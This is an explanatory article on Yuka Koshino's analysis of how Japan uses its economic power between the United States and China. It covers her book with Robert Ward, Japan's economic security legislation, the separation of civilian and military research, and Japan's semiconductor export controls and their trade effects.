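# Yuka Koshino on Japan's Position in US–China Technology Competition

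## Who is Yuka Koshino, and what problem does she address?

Yuka Koshino is a Japanese researcher on security, defence and technology policy who writes mainly about Japan and its alliance with the United States. From 2020 to 2023 she worked at the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a think tank in London. Her fullest treatment of Japan's place between the United States and China is a short 2022 book, written with her IISS colleague Robert Ward, on geo-economics, the use of economic instruments to secure foreign-policy aims and project power. Japan relies on the United States for its defence, trades more with China than with any other country, and has a constitution that limits its use of armed force. Economic tools therefore matter more to Japan than to most large states, but the rivalry between the United States and China makes them harder to use.

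Koshino earned a law degree from Keio University in 2016 and a master's in Asian studies from Georgetown. She reported for the Tokyo bureaus of the Wall Street Journal, the Economist and the Japan Times, analysed Asia's high-tech and defence industries for two Washington consultancies, and then joined the Japan Chair at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. She moved to London to join the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) on a fellowship for young researchers from Asia Pacific Initiative (API), a Tokyo think tank (*Yuka Koshino selected as API's Matsumoto-Samata Fellow and dispatched to UK's IISS*, 2020). According to API, she was to study Japanese defence policy and economic statecraft there, and do some work on *The Military Balance*, the institute's survey of the world's armed forces.

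She was a research fellow at the IISS for Japanese security and defence policy in 2020–21 and for security and technology policy in 2022–23. An undated speaker's biography from the Japan America Society of Chicago lists her as an associate fellow of the IISS after that, and as a fellow at Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation, and the Trilateral Commission, a forum for politicians, executives and scholars from North America, Europe and Asia. *Yuka Koshino*, an entry in the online staff directory The Org, dates the Trilateral fellowship from January 2024 and lists it as current, but this is weak evidence of what she does now. The latest book in the Chicago biography is *Japan and the IISS*, a 2023 volume on Western and Japanese strategic thought that she edited with Ward and Matthieu Lebreton.

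Her own views, apart from Ward's, are easiest to see in an August 2021 IISS article, *Is Japan ready for civil–military 'integration'?* That year's defence white paper had urged the armed forces to draw on civilian advances in fields such as AI and quantum technology, but Koshino (2021) doubted that Japan's institutions could manage it. In 2017 the defence ministry's procurement agency had raised its fund for basic research with possible military uses from 600 million yen to 11 billion, but the number of universities taking part kept falling. Also in 2017, the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, repeated its pledges of 1950 and 1967 never to do research for military purposes. The defence minister did not have a seat on the government's main science and technology council either. The law lets the prime minister invite any cabinet minister, so Koshino read the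 absence as a political choice.

She argued that this separation of laboratories from the defence ministry would make it harder for Japan to keep up with the technology competition between the United States and China. It might also lead Japan to leak dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses) to its competitors. The problem she described was mostly domestic and concerned how Japan organises itself.

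### The book with Robert Ward

In *Japan's Effectiveness as a Geo-Economic Actor*, a short study in the IISS's Adelphi series, Koshino and Ward (2022) widen the question from defence research to economic power as a whole. Ward holds the IISS Japan Chair and was editorial director of the Economist Intelligence Unit. They start from the observation that for decades after the war Japan had one of the world's largest economies but often got less influence from it than its size would suggest. They think Tokyo has become more effective since, and they ask why it used to underperform, how its understanding of economic power changed, and what it could feasibly do next.

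Koshino and Ward combine economics, political economy, foreign policy and security policy with interviews of policymakers. Their notes record conversations in July 2021 with Tatsuya Terazawa, a former senior trade official, and Yoichi Funabashi, the chairman of Asia Pacific Initiative. Such interviews are good evidence of what officials thought they were doing, but weaker evidence of whether it worked. The praise on the book's cover also calls for caution, because both endorsers had ties to Koshino or the IISS. Bill Emmott, who chaired the IISS trustees, writes that in economic statecraft Japan "acts its true size", with more autonomy than in its classic diplomacy. The other endorsement comes from Funabashi, whose organisation had sent Koshino to London.

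Four chapters follow the introduction. The first traces Japan's changing outlook since the war. The second covers the means, from early bilateral dealings and what Koshino and Ward call a "mixed record" in multilateral bodies to the reforms of Shinzo Abe, prime minister in 2006–07 and again from 2012 to 2020. The third covers implementation and four factors that help or hinder it, including the United States. In the last, they discuss Japan's future effectiveness and present the country as a possible template for other middle powers.

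Japan has since loosened some of the military limits in their account. Takshashila Institution's *Journey of Japan's Defence Transformation* (2026) describes the post-war settlement as a mixture of a public identity as a peace-loving nation and a practical commitment to deterrence with the minimum necessary forces. In April 2026 Japan lifted its ban on exporting lethal weapons, and it can now sell defence equipment to 17 countries, according to Chen's *Japan's defence outreach to counter China in the region hits hidden roadblocks* (2026). Japan's dependence on China has been harder to reduce. The Star's *As Japan looks to strengthen its defences and security strategy, analysts warn* (2026) reports that an updated National Security Strategy introduces the idea of "collective resilience" to reduce reliance on China for minerals, energy and food.

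### Four terms

Geo-economics can be friendly, as with Japanese aid to India, or coercive. Japan faced the coercive kind in 2010, after its authorities arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near the Senkaku islands, which Japan controls and China claims. China then cut off exports to Japan of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Nagino and Glosserman (2025), in *Japan Sets the Pace for Private Sector Economic Security Management*, write that the cutoff shook Japanese decision-makers and alerted them to such dangers earlier than other governments.

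Economic security, *keizai anzenhoshō* in Japanese, is the policy of protecting supply chains, infrastructure and technology from foreign pressure or loss. For example, a government may check who supplies a power company's control systems. In 2020 the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) defined economic security as "ensuring Japan's independence, survival and prosperity from an economic perspective", as Åsa Malmström Rognes quotes in *Japan's Approach to Economic Security* (2026), a brief from the European Institute of Japanese Studies (EIJS) in Stockholm. This definition is very broad, while the European Union, she notes, has avoided defining the term and concentrates on reducing particular risks. Economic security overlaps with geo-economics but is mostly defensive, whereas Koshino and Ward are also interested in what Japan can get other countries to do.

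The same LDP report set out two aims that have shaped policy ever since. Strategic autonomy means not depending on any one country for essential goods and technology. The state pursues this aim when it helps pay for a chip factory in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, so that Japanese carmakers and electronics firms have a source at home. Strategic indispensability means making things that other countries cannot do without. A common example is Japanese firms' strength in photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers use to print circuits. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *The shift from economic security to geoeconomics* describes the hope that foreign governments will think twice before coercing a country so vital to their supply chains.

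The two aims can conflict, because autonomy means Japan depends less on other countries, while indispensability means they keep depending on Japan. A supplier has leverage over a customer only while it keeps selling to that customer, so if Japan withdrew from the Chinese market to gain autonomy, it would lose some of its leverage there.

### How Japan's outlook changed

Shigeru Yoshida, prime minister for most of the period from 1946 to 1954, put reconstruction first and left much of Japan's security to the American alliance. This policy is usually called the Yoshida Doctrine, as in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of Michael Green's study of Abe's grand strategy. Koshino and Ward use the term "low posture".

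They date the first large changes to the 1970s, the decade of the oil shocks and of President Nixon's overhaul of the international monetary system. Funabashi was then among the first to develop a theory of economic security, a term still used in the 2020s. A study group under Prime Minister Masayoshi Ohira used the term as part of "comprehensive security", which put economic cooperation and resource policy alongside military defence.

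In the 1980s, Japan came under pressure from its own ally, the United States. Washington pushed Tokyo into managed trade in semiconductors in 1986, and Koshino and Ward see "strong echoes" of that episode in the purchase targets that the first Trump administration imposed on China in 2020. In 1987 it emerged that a company in the Toshiba group had sold sensitive machine tools to the Soviet Union, and the US Senate voted to ban Toshiba's sales in America for two years. People in Tokyo who remembered those years knew that the United States, too, would use access to its market as a weapon. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States had a different complaint, that Japan should play a broader role in the world.

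Japanese opinion turned against China slowly. The strategist Masataka Kosaka predicted in 1996 that China would be Japan's largest problem in the first half of the next century, but as late as 2009 Prime Minister Yukio Hatoyama was promoting an East Asian community. The rare-earth cutoff followed in 2010. Koshino and Ward identify four triggers for Japan's change of mind during China's rise this century. Besides the cutoff, they cite in their notes China's win over Japan for the contract to build Indonesia's first high-speed railway in 2015, its 99-year lease on the Sri Lankan port of Hambantota, and its cybersecurity and intelligence laws of 2017. Japan's defence ministry first wrote about China's fusion of military and civilian technology in its 2018 white paper.

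Koshino and Ward call Abe's time in office a "structural break". They divide his measures into internal balancing, which meant strengthening Japan's economy, institutions and capabilities, and external balancing, which meant building coalitions abroad with an economic focus, including through the Free and Open Indo-Pacific policy of 2016. The term "break" describes Abe's strategy better than Japan's trade with China. His government stayed out of the China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2015, but in October 2018 Japan and China signed 52 memorandums on joint projects in third countries.

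*State Transformation and Social Forces Under the Shadow of Economic Security* traces the current policy to two reorganisations in 2019. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) opened a section for economic security, and the foreign ministry created three new units. The National Security Secretariat added an economic team in 2020, and in October 2021 Fumio Kishida's new government appointed the first minister for economic security.

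### The Economic Security Promotion Act

Parliament passed the Economic Security Promotion Act in 2022, some months after Koshino and Ward had finished their interviews. The Act has four pillars.

The first is a stable supply of critical materials. The government picks goods based on whether the population's survival depends on them, how much Japan relies on foreign suppliers, and how likely foreign action is to interrupt supply. Manufacturers of those goods can submit a supply plan and receive a subsidy if the government approves it. The list includes semiconductors, storage batteries, fertilisers, permanent magnets, critical minerals and natural gas. Nagino and Glosserman report that the government had certified 85 plans by June 2024, with subsidies of about $6 billion. METI's *経済安全保障・貿易管理を巡る最近の動向* (2025), an official overview of recent policy, puts the larger overall budget at 2.4 trillion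 yen for 12 categories of material.

The second pillar is infrastructure, where the state regulates companies rather than funding them. More than 200 companies in 15 sectors, such as energy, finance and logistics, must undergo a government review when they install critical information systems. They have to name their suppliers at every level of the supply chain, and the government can require them to change suppliers. Some regulators have asked companies to exclude Chinese and Russian firms altogether.

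The third pillar pays 500 billion yen for research on 50 critical technologies, in fields that include AI, quantum computing, space and the oceans. Under the fourth, the government can keep patent applications secret in 25 sensitive fields, such as stealth aircraft and nuclear fuel reprocessing, and it compensates inventors for their losses. The patent rules and the infrastructure reviews began in May 2024. That month parliament passed a separate law on security clearances, which extends the protection of state secrets to economic information.

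Export controls and foreign investment screening fall outside the Act, under an older law, the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. The measures that most directly affect trade with China therefore have a different legal basis from the subsidies.

The government proposed an amendment in March 2026. It would let firms borrow from a state bank for certain projects in emerging economies that make international transport networks more resilient, with the bank carrying part of the risk. The United Service Institution of India's *Japan Geoeconomic Strategy* lists other changes. The revision extends the supply-chain rules, which originally covered only physical goods, to services and the protection and repair of undersea cables. It also adds healthcare to the critical infrastructure sectors and gives the National Security Secretariat an economic security think tank.

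It is unclear how much the Act will reduce Japan's exposure. EIJS expects domestic production to grow in the favoured sectors, but it doesn't expect any of them to become self-sufficient, because Japan lacks the raw materials and some of the inputs. Surveys of major Japanese companies in 2023 and 2024 suggest that firms often changed their supply chains in response to other countries' tariffs and export controls, and less because of Tokyo's policies. The companies worried most about US–China relations, and many had few alternative sources for key materials and parts because their production networks already spanned East Asia.

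## What does she think decides whether Japan can use its economic power?

Koshino and Ward presented their book at the University of Tokyo in July 2022. In her half of the seminar, Koshino described four factors that affect how Japan can use its economic power: its openness to the world, coordination between government and industry, the anti-militarism that separates defence from civilian research, and management of the US alliance. The four factors come from the book's third chapter, so they are also Ward's, but their concern with laboratories and technology fits Koshino's earlier work.

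### Openness to the world

Koshino credited Abe and his successor with turning Japan from an inward-looking *shimaguni*, or island country, into a key player in regional affairs, but she doubted the change would last. Japan's strict border controls during the pandemic worried her. She argued that a more open Japan would find it easier to strengthen its partnerships and form new ones. Most of Japan's economic tools, such as trade agreements and technical standards, only work if other countries join in, and a country that shuts out their students and business travellers is a less attractive partner.

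The border controls don't seem to have done much damage. Koshino and Ward cite a poll that the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore ran in late 2020 and early 2021, when Japan's borders were largely closed. 67% of Southeast Asian respondents expressed confidence in Japan as a partner for hedging against US–China rivalry, while 17% expressed confidence in China. Since the seminar, Japan has kept its active foreign policy through two changes of prime minister, from Kishida to Shigeru Ishiba and then to Sanae Takaichi. Koshino's worry would be better founded if a government let agreements lapse because voters had turned against foreign ties.

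### Government and industry

Koshino also saw a gap between policymakers and the rest of Japanese society. The government had new institutions for economic security, but private companies own most of the technology and decide where to invest. She observed that many industries were not yet convinced by the government's plans for critical technologies such as 5G and AI. If a company doubts there will be a market, it invests too little or buys from the cheapest supplier, and officials then lack the products they need to carry out their strategy.

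She gave no figures for this, though the book's notes include some cases. In 2021 the press reported that the messaging company Line had exposed Japanese users' data to an affiliate in China, and that a stake held by a unit of China's Tencent in the online retailer Rakuten had raised security fears. The notes also cite evidence that the governing party's factions lost income after the electoral reforms of the 1990s, partly because business gave them less, which suggests that one of the old links between politicians and companies had weakened.

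Company surveys allow a partial check, although they ask about economic security in general, not 5G or AI. In late 2021, Asia Pacific Initiative sent a questionnaire to 100 firms and research institutions that it considered critical to economic security. According to The Japan Times (2022), 60.8% of respondents said tensions between Washington and Beijing had affected their business, and 12.5% felt caught between the two. In the latest round, the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Survey Results of 100 Japanese Companies on Economic Security 2025* (2026), 76.6% of the 77 respondents reported an effect, and 81.8% described themselves as strongly aware of economic security. The organisers choose companies with a stake in the subject, so awareness among ordinary firms is probably lower.

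Satisfaction with the government is much lower than awareness. No policy measure satisfied more than about a quarter of respondents, and the usual answer was "neither". Only 9.3% were satisfied that the government kept corporate profits in mind when making policy, up from 2.7% a year earlier. Companies seem to have accepted that economic security matters, but few think the policy serves their business. This supports a narrower version of Koshino's 2022 claim.

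*Firm Responses to Economic Security* (Ito, Jinji and Naoi, 2026) combined a survey of Japanese manufacturers with data on each firm. Firms that make inputs for other firms were more likely to switch suppliers if they were more exposed to exports to North America, which suggests that customers pass pressure up the supply chain. Changes to export-control practice depended more on a firm's capacity, including its use of government information. The link with government information fits Koshino's view that coordination matters, though firms that already plan to act may also be the ones that ask for help. The finding on suppliers fits her view less well, because a company can change suppliers to satisfy an American buyer without persuasion from the Japanese government.

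### Anti-militarism and research

Koshino called anti-militarism an ideological challenge. She argued that it remains strong in Japanese society and impedes contact between the defence and civilian sectors, which she thinks harms Japan.

One factor is innovation. Much of the relevant research is civilian, so the armed forces need "spin-ons", civilian advances adapted for defence. In *Is Japan ready for civil–military 'integration'?*, Koshino noted that Japan spent much less on defence research than the United States and China, and less than Britain and South Korea. The defence ministry could not close the gap alone. Its procurement agency had just created a director to follow technological trends and a division to bring academic results into defence. She considered both vital because the ministry had so little money for basic research.

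The other harm is leakage. Defence officials have a better idea than researchers of which results a foreign military could use, so a laboratory that never talks to them may share such results with a foreign partner without seeing the risk. Koshino gave quantum technology, where some Japanese universities do world-class work, as an example of what was at stake, but she cited no actual leak. Tighter protection would also conflict somewhat with her call for openness, since it usually means more checks on foreign students and partners.

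The separation extended to the government's own committees. Nobukatsu Kanehara, a former senior security official whom Koshino and Ward interviewed, said the main science and technology council "doesn't do defence". Asia Pacific Initiative published a commentary with a similar complaint, that the 18-member panel advising on economic security legislation had no defence specialist.

The case for keeping the separation starts with Japan's wartime military research, which Tadaaki Kimoto recalls included poison gas, biological weapons and human experimentation. The Science Council of Japan's *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017) expressed remorse for scientists' part in the war effort, but most of its argument concerned the conditions research needs. It argued that researchers need autonomy, above all the freedom to publish, because political powers have often restricted or mobilised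 science. The council objected that the defence ministry's fund selected projects for their likely use in future equipment, and that officials, not outside experts, supervised the work in progress. It wanted more money for civilian research instead. It also warned that others might use results for aggressive ends whatever the scientists intended. It therefore asked each university to review the ethics and technical merits of proposals that might serve military research, a milder demand than its older pledges.

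The defence ministry's procurement agency answers part of this in its 2026 guide for applicants, which says that outside experts judge the proposals, ministry staff do not intervene in the content of research, and researchers may publish their results. These assurances address publication better than they address the direction of research. An article in the Chinese magazine Globe, which is hostile to Japanese rearmament, makes the fair point that money shapes priorities even if no official interferes.

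Another objection to Koshino's argument is that Japan built its strong position in chip materials while the separation between civilian and military technology was in force. At a Tokyo symposium in 2025, the British defence economist Trevor Taylor said that civil and commercial technology made up more than 90% of defence technology, according to *Navigating the New Era of Defense Industrial Strategies* (2026) from NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute. If most technology moves from civilian to military use, separation clearly harms the armed forces. It is less clear that it does much harm to the civilian economy, which Koshino's claim about economic power also requires.

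Her main piece of evidence, the falling number of universities in the fund, is out of date. Universities and similar institutions submitted 28 applications in 2023 and 44 in 2024, according to China News Service, citing a British trade publication. The defence ministry counted 123 in 2025. In 2026 there were 291, more than half of a record 560 applications, and universities led 30 of the 47 successful projects, according to the Russian outlet Sputnik, citing the Kyodo news agency. Nagoya, Osaka and Keio were among 11 universities that won money for the first time. The largest group of projects was in medicine and medical engineering, which the ministry had just added to the call.

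Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities 'cautiously commit' to defence research* (2026) attributes the change to financial pressure as well as shifting attitudes. The Science Council has softened too. Misato Matsuoka of Teikyo University describes its position on dual-use technology since 2022 as more measured (South China Morning Post, quoted by the Russian outlet Vesti). The government's science plan of March 2026 also calls science and technology an indispensable foundation for national security goals, according to a critical report in the Communist Party newspaper Akahata. If tight budgets and a better offer could persuade the universities within three years, anti-militarism was probably a weaker barrier than Koshino supposed.

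The book gives some support to this reading. In a note, Koshino and Ward say that ideology matters less for Japan's geo-economic strategy than for its defence policy. They also cite the space programme, where the barrier gave way earlier. China destroyed a satellite in a missile test in 2007, and a year later Japan passed a law allowing the defensive military use of space.

### The United States as enabler and constraint

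Koshino considers managing the US alliance critical to Japan's economic interests. She warned that trying to coordinate economic security policy with Washington could turn Japan inward and reveal differences between the two countries. The likely mechanism is that American rules require Japanese firms to give up business, the firms and their ministries resist, and Tokyo then focuses on protecting itself instead of building coalitions.

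The alliance has also enabled Japan to build much of its economic power. Koshino and Ward describe how the United States changed its policy when the Cold War began and rebuilt Japan as a bulwark against communism. Manufacturing American military equipment during the Korean War sped up Japan's recovery, and Japan then joined the US-led economic institutions.

Washington has repeatedly treated Japan's technological success as a threat. In the 1986 chip agreement, Tokyo promised to stop Japanese companies from selling chips abroad below cost. A side letter recorded the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would win more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years. In 1987 the Reagan administration decided that Japan was not complying and put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese electronics and other goods. Japanese firms' share of the world chip market fell from about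 half in the late 1980s to about a tenth three decades later. The agreement was only one cause of this decline, since Japanese companies also lost ground to South Korean memory makers and missed the industry's shift to having separate firms design and manufacture chips.

Japan planned to develop the FS-X fighter itself, but under American pressure agreed to develop it jointly with the United States, based on the F-16. Members of Congress then objected that the project would give Japan the skills to compete in civil aircraft. The administration of George H. W. Bush reopened the deal in 1989, secured about 40% of the production work for American companies and restricted Japan's access to the flight-control software. The fighter, now called the F-2, still carried advanced Japanese technology. In their paper for NIDS, Hideaki Watanabe and Atsushi Ikegami credit Japan's consumer electronics industry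 with supporting the fighter's radar and composite materials.

In January 2020 the US Treasury named Australia, Canada and Britain as countries whose investors would face lighter security screening, but left out Japan. It cited the three countries' intelligence-sharing and defence-industrial ties with the United States. This connects Koshino's concerns, because a country that keeps its defence sector apart and has weak rules for protecting secrets is harder for Washington to trust with sensitive technology. Japan's 2024 law on security clearances addresses part of that problem. Trust still has limits, as President Biden showed in January 2025 when he blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel on national security grounds. The deal went through that June only after the American government obtained a "golden share" with veto rights.

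In the Institute of Geoeconomics survey, 63.6% of Japanese companies cited changes in costs and sales from American regulations, including tariffs, as an effect of the US–China rivalry, and 42.9% cited Chinese export controls. Still, 84.4% wanted Japan to maintain and strengthen its alliance with the United States.

### Does Japan lead or follow?

Koshino and Ward argue that Japan increasingly acts on its own judgement. Their best example is the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a regional trade agreement that President Trump abandoned in 2017. Abe's government kept the other 10 members together and preserved most of the text. Koshino and Ward also argue that Abe used Trump's hard line on China as cover for building coalitions to balance Chinese power. They report that Japanese investors had $259 billion in unfinished infrastructure projects in five Southeast Asian countries in mid-2021, compared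 with China's $157 billion. In a review of a book by Saori Katada, the Australian Institute of International Affairs borrows the phrase "underappreciated power" to describe Japan and sees its presence as a limit on Chinese ambitions.

The opposite view is that Japan has become a more active follower. Most of its new partners are American allies or friends, and most of its new frameworks include the United States or support American strategy. The early history in Koshino and Ward's book partly fits this view. Prime Minister Hayato Ikeda opened semi-private trade with China in 1962, but Tokyo could not go much further because it needed to stay in line with Washington over Vietnam and wanted Okinawa back. In July 1971, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato learned only minutes in advance that President Nixon would announce an opening to China. Japan then restored relations with Beijing in September 1972,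 years before the United States did.

In these cases, Japan led when Washington had withdrawn or had already changed its mind. Japan had much less freedom to act when the United States cared strongly about the outcome, as it did over China in the 1960s and chips in the 1980s. American pressure over chip exports to China is therefore a harder test of Japan's ability to act independently than the trade agreement was.

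Fighter aircraft are an exception. Japan is developing its next fighter with Britain and Italy rather than the United States. *Understanding the Relaxation of Japan's Defence Export Rules*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the looser rules give Japan more freedom of action in such projects. Japan had no comparable choice in the 1980s, though having one now does not make it independent of Washington.

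Koshino and Ward expect Japan to pursue "economic interoperability" with the United States and other partners rather than independence. Tokyo would manage economic policy with its ally much as it already manages defence. They think Japan would be less powerful this way than under full rearmament, but still effective. They consider it unlikely that Japan will return to being passive, and equally unlikely that it will acquire offensive forces, which they thought would mean dismantling its pacifist constitution. In December 2022, however, the government decided to acquire missiles that can strike bases on enemy territory, without amending the constitution.

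### Three conditions and a template for middle powers

Koshino ended her Tokyo talk with three conditions for staying effective: a healthy economy, continued investment in security, and more exchange between the military and civilian sectors. A healthy economy may be the hardest to secure. The book's notes cite a forecast that Japan's working-age population will shrink by about 1% a year until 2050, which, with modest productivity growth, implies long-run economic growth below 1%. Security spending competes for the same slow-growing resources. China News Service puts the defence budget for fiscal 2027 at a record 8.9 trillion yen.

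Economic health and security also support each other. Watanabe and Ikegami argue in their NIDS paper that Japan's makers of advanced materials depend on orders for ordinary mass-produced goods. These orders keep the factories busy and pay for the skilled workers and inspection equipment that specialised defence parts also need. If cheaper foreign competitors win those orders, Japan may lose its production of defence parts too, even though its engineers still know how to make them.

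Koshino's interest in civil–military exchange has moved towards companies. By December 2025 she was a principal at Ferocity Capital, and at the NIDS symposium she asked how traditional defence contractors saw the growing role of start-ups. Christine Michienzi of CSIS replied that in the United States, civilian technology was already going directly into military equipment, including technology from start-ups, and that some established contractors were struggling to keep up. Japan has since moved in the same direction. Defence Connect's *Japan turns to dual-use technology to power a new defence industrial strategy* describes a fast-track procurement programme that lets start-ups into the defence sector.

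Koshino and Ward present Japan's experience as a model for middle powers, states with real influence but less power than the United States or China. Their argument implies that middle powers should accept the limits on their military power, coordinate economic policy with a large ally, build coalitions with other states and help write rules early. Ward's reason, given at the Tokyo seminar, was that middle powers have a responsibility to stop great powers from "rewriting the rules as they wish".

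Countries of moderate size can pool research costs, as Japan, Britain and Italy are doing with their fighter, but few can match Japan's finances. When Koshino and Ward wrote, Japan was one of the world's largest creditors and the second-largest contributor to the IMF and the World Bank. Its banks lent more to Southeast Asia's five largest economies than French, British and American banks combined. A middle power without that money would have to rely much more on coalitions.

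## Can Japan follow Washington on chips, quantum and AI while trading with China?

Koshino does not appear to have published anything on the chip export controls that Japan introduced in 2023. Her comments on quantum technology and AI are about research, industry and rules. In the question session at the 2022 Tokyo seminar, she said Japan should lead in creating norms for new fields such as AI and space. She and Ward also wanted Japan to defend existing rules. Two days before the seminar, the pair discussed supply chains and dual-use technology with Japanese companies at a symposium, according to its host, the Institute of Geoeconomics (2022).

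Koshino came closest to the subject when she warned that coordinating economic security with Washington could expose differences and turn Japan inward. Less than three months later, the United States announced chip rules that it would soon press its allies to match. Those rules are a good test of her warning, though she has not drawn conclusions from them herself.

### The American rules and Japan's version

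An export control requires a government licence to sell listed goods or technology abroad. In October 2022 the United States used such controls to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. According to *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, a paper by Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, the Chinese plants affected include those that make processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips), working memory at 18 nanometres or below, and flash memory with at least 128 layers.

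METI wrote in an English-language overview of American policy that the aim behind these rules was absolute superiority over China in chips, whereas Washington had previously sought relative superiority.

The United States could not restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment alone. American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research make many of the critical machines, but Washington also needed two other suppliers, Japan's Tokyo Electron and the Netherlands' ASML, according to the Taipei Times (2023). An earlier study by Hayakawa found that American and Dutch exports of this equipment to China fell after the October 2022 rules, while Japan's did not.

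Japan announced its own controls on 31 March 2023 and enforced them from 23 July. They cover 23 types of equipment: 11 for depositing thin films on a wafer, four for lithography (printing the circuit pattern with light), three for cleaning, three for etching, one for heat treatment and one for inspecting the masks used in the most advanced lithography. A company needs an individual licence for each sale of these machines to any of about 160 countries, including China. A blanket licence covers 42 other destinations, among them Taiwan and Singapore.

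METI said the controls were meant to prevent military use and took account of other countries' latest controls on chip equipment. The government denied that it was aligning itself with the American measures. The Japanese rules don't formally single out China, and CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* points out that they apply to all destinations. But sales to China and Taiwan are licensed differently, so the rules burden sales to China much more.

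American controls also reach further than Japanese ones. CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, written shortly before Japan's rules took effect, explains that American law can cover a foreign-made product that relies on American technology, even if the product never enters the United States. Japanese law covers only the first export, so if a foreign buyer resells a licensed Japanese machine to another country, METI can only rely on the exporter's promise to report the resale. American rules also restrict American engineers who help advanced chip plants in China, while Japanese engineers living abroad face no such limit. Japan also had no way to screen its companies' overseas chip investments on security grounds. To match Washington on engineers or investment, Tokyo would need new legislation rather than additions to its control list.

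### What Japan has added since 2023

When Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute published *Japan’s Export Control on Quantum Technology*, quantum cryptography was the only quantum technology that needed a Japanese export licence. In July 2024 METI added quantum computers, scanning electron microscopes and certain chips to the controls. The change also covered the know-how for gate-all-around transistors, a design used in the newest chips, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japan updates Listed Controlled Items to include sensitive items*.

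A larger set of additions to Japan's export controls came into force on 28 May 2025. Hamamoto (2026), in *Japan's 2025 Advanced Semiconductor Export Control Amendment and All-Destination Licensing*, counts 21 items. They include more chipmaking machines, inspection tools, masks, materials, design software and the high-memory-bandwidth chips that matter for AI. They also include cryogenic cooling equipment, which many quantum computers need because they work only near absolute zero. CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2025) describes the proposed additions as more specific and technical than the earlier controls.

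Controls on goods can miss a harmless-looking product sold to a worrying customer, so Japan also keeps an End User List of foreign organisations. It added 42 names worldwide in February 2025, and press reports collected by Market Access Map put the number of Chinese organisations on the list at about 110. An exporter normally has to apply for a licence before selling to a listed buyer, but listing is not an embargo, as Baker McKenzie's *Updates regarding export controls and sanctions against the Russian Federation etc* explains. The list originally dealt with missiles and weapons of mass destruction, and Japan added a category for conventional weapons in September 2025.

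Japan has also begun to regulate the transfer of manufacturing know-how. Since the end of 2024, companies have had to report certain planned deals, such as moving production to a foreign joint venture, before they sign the contract. Officials then discuss the risks with the company and normally decide within 30 days whether it must apply for a licence. The rules originally covered 15 technologies, including ways of making ceramic capacitors and the raw fibre for carbon composites. They address two of Koshino's concerns, leakage of technology and weak contact between government and industry, although they begin with companies rather than the university laboratories she wrote about.

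The controls may widen again. TIMEWELL (2026), a company that advises exporters, found no newly enacted changes to the chip rules as of 6 November, but the government had opened another proposal for public comment on 19 October.

### How a toolmaker would sell to a Chinese plant

A Japanese company that wants to sell a wafer-cleaning machine to a chip plant in China first checks the machine's specifications against METI's list. The 2023 controls cover, for example, machines that remove impurities in a vacuum. If the machine matches, the company must apply for an individual licence and show who will use the machine and for what. METI can approve the sale if it sees no risk of military use. The company could ship the same machine to a plant in Taiwan under a blanket licence.

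Even if the Chinese plant would accept an older model that is not on the list, the company has to check the buyer. Rules in force since 9 October 2025 divide unlisted goods into two groups. According to the Tokyo law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025), they are stricter on "core items" with a high risk of military use, such as certain semiconductors and machine tools. An exporter of core items may need a licence if it knows the goods will help make conventional weapons, or if the buyer itself gives cause for concern. METI can also order a company to apply for a licence.

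The company must then check American law. It may also need Washington's permission if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of the machine's value, or if the machine is the direct product of certain American technology or software. It should check the rules on American persons before sending an American engineer to install the machine at an advanced plant. A company that uses few American parts and no American staff on the project may only have to follow Japanese rules, which is why Washington wanted Japan to have its own controls.

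### Japanese equipment exports after the controls

China was the largest buyer of Japanese chipmaking equipment before the controls. In 2022 Japan exported $19 billion of this equipment, including $5.8 billion (30%) to China and Hong Kong. It also exported $2 billion of inspection equipment, 20% of it to China and Hong Kong. A large fall in these sales would have been costly for some of Japan's most competitive companies.

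Hayakawa and colleagues tested for such a fall using monthly Japanese export data for 151 countries from January 2021 to December 2023. They compared exports to China with exports to the 42 blanket-licence destinations before and after enforcement, and chipmaking equipment with 27 similar kinds of machinery that Japan did not control. Their model accounts for lasting differences in what countries buy, changes in worldwide demand for each product, and changes in each country's overall demand, with a separate term for the American rules of October 2022.

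They found that after enforcement, exports of chipmaking equipment to China were about 75% higher than the comparison would predict (the estimated coefficient is 0.562, which converts to a percentage as 100 × (e^0.562 − 1)). Two alternative versions of the model, which allow for seasonal patterns and for existing trends, give 70% and 78%. In the four months between the announcement and enforcement, exports were about 21% higher, though this estimate is less certain. Exports of inspection equipment to China roughly doubled on the same measure, while those to other countries that needed individual licences fell by about half.

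This does not prove that export controls increase exports. Japanese trade statistics put all chipmaking equipment under a single code, so they mix the 22 controlled types with many machines that companies could still sell freely. Chinese plants may have bought more older machines while sales of the controlled ones fell. Japan's exports to the comparison group, the blanket-licence countries, dropped after March 2023, mainly because of Taiwan, and this makes the increase for China look larger. The data also cover only five months of enforcement, which is too short to show whether Chinese buyers were stocking up.

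Chinese import statistics support the idea of a shift between products, although their ten equipment groups still combine controlled and uncontrolled machines. Imports from Japan of one kind of film-deposition machine fell by about 65% after enforcement began. Imports of steppers, a type of lithography machine, rose to about five times the expected level. Hayakawa and colleagues suggest that these steppers were older models not covered by the controls, and that Chinese companies may have used them to make power chips for electric cars.

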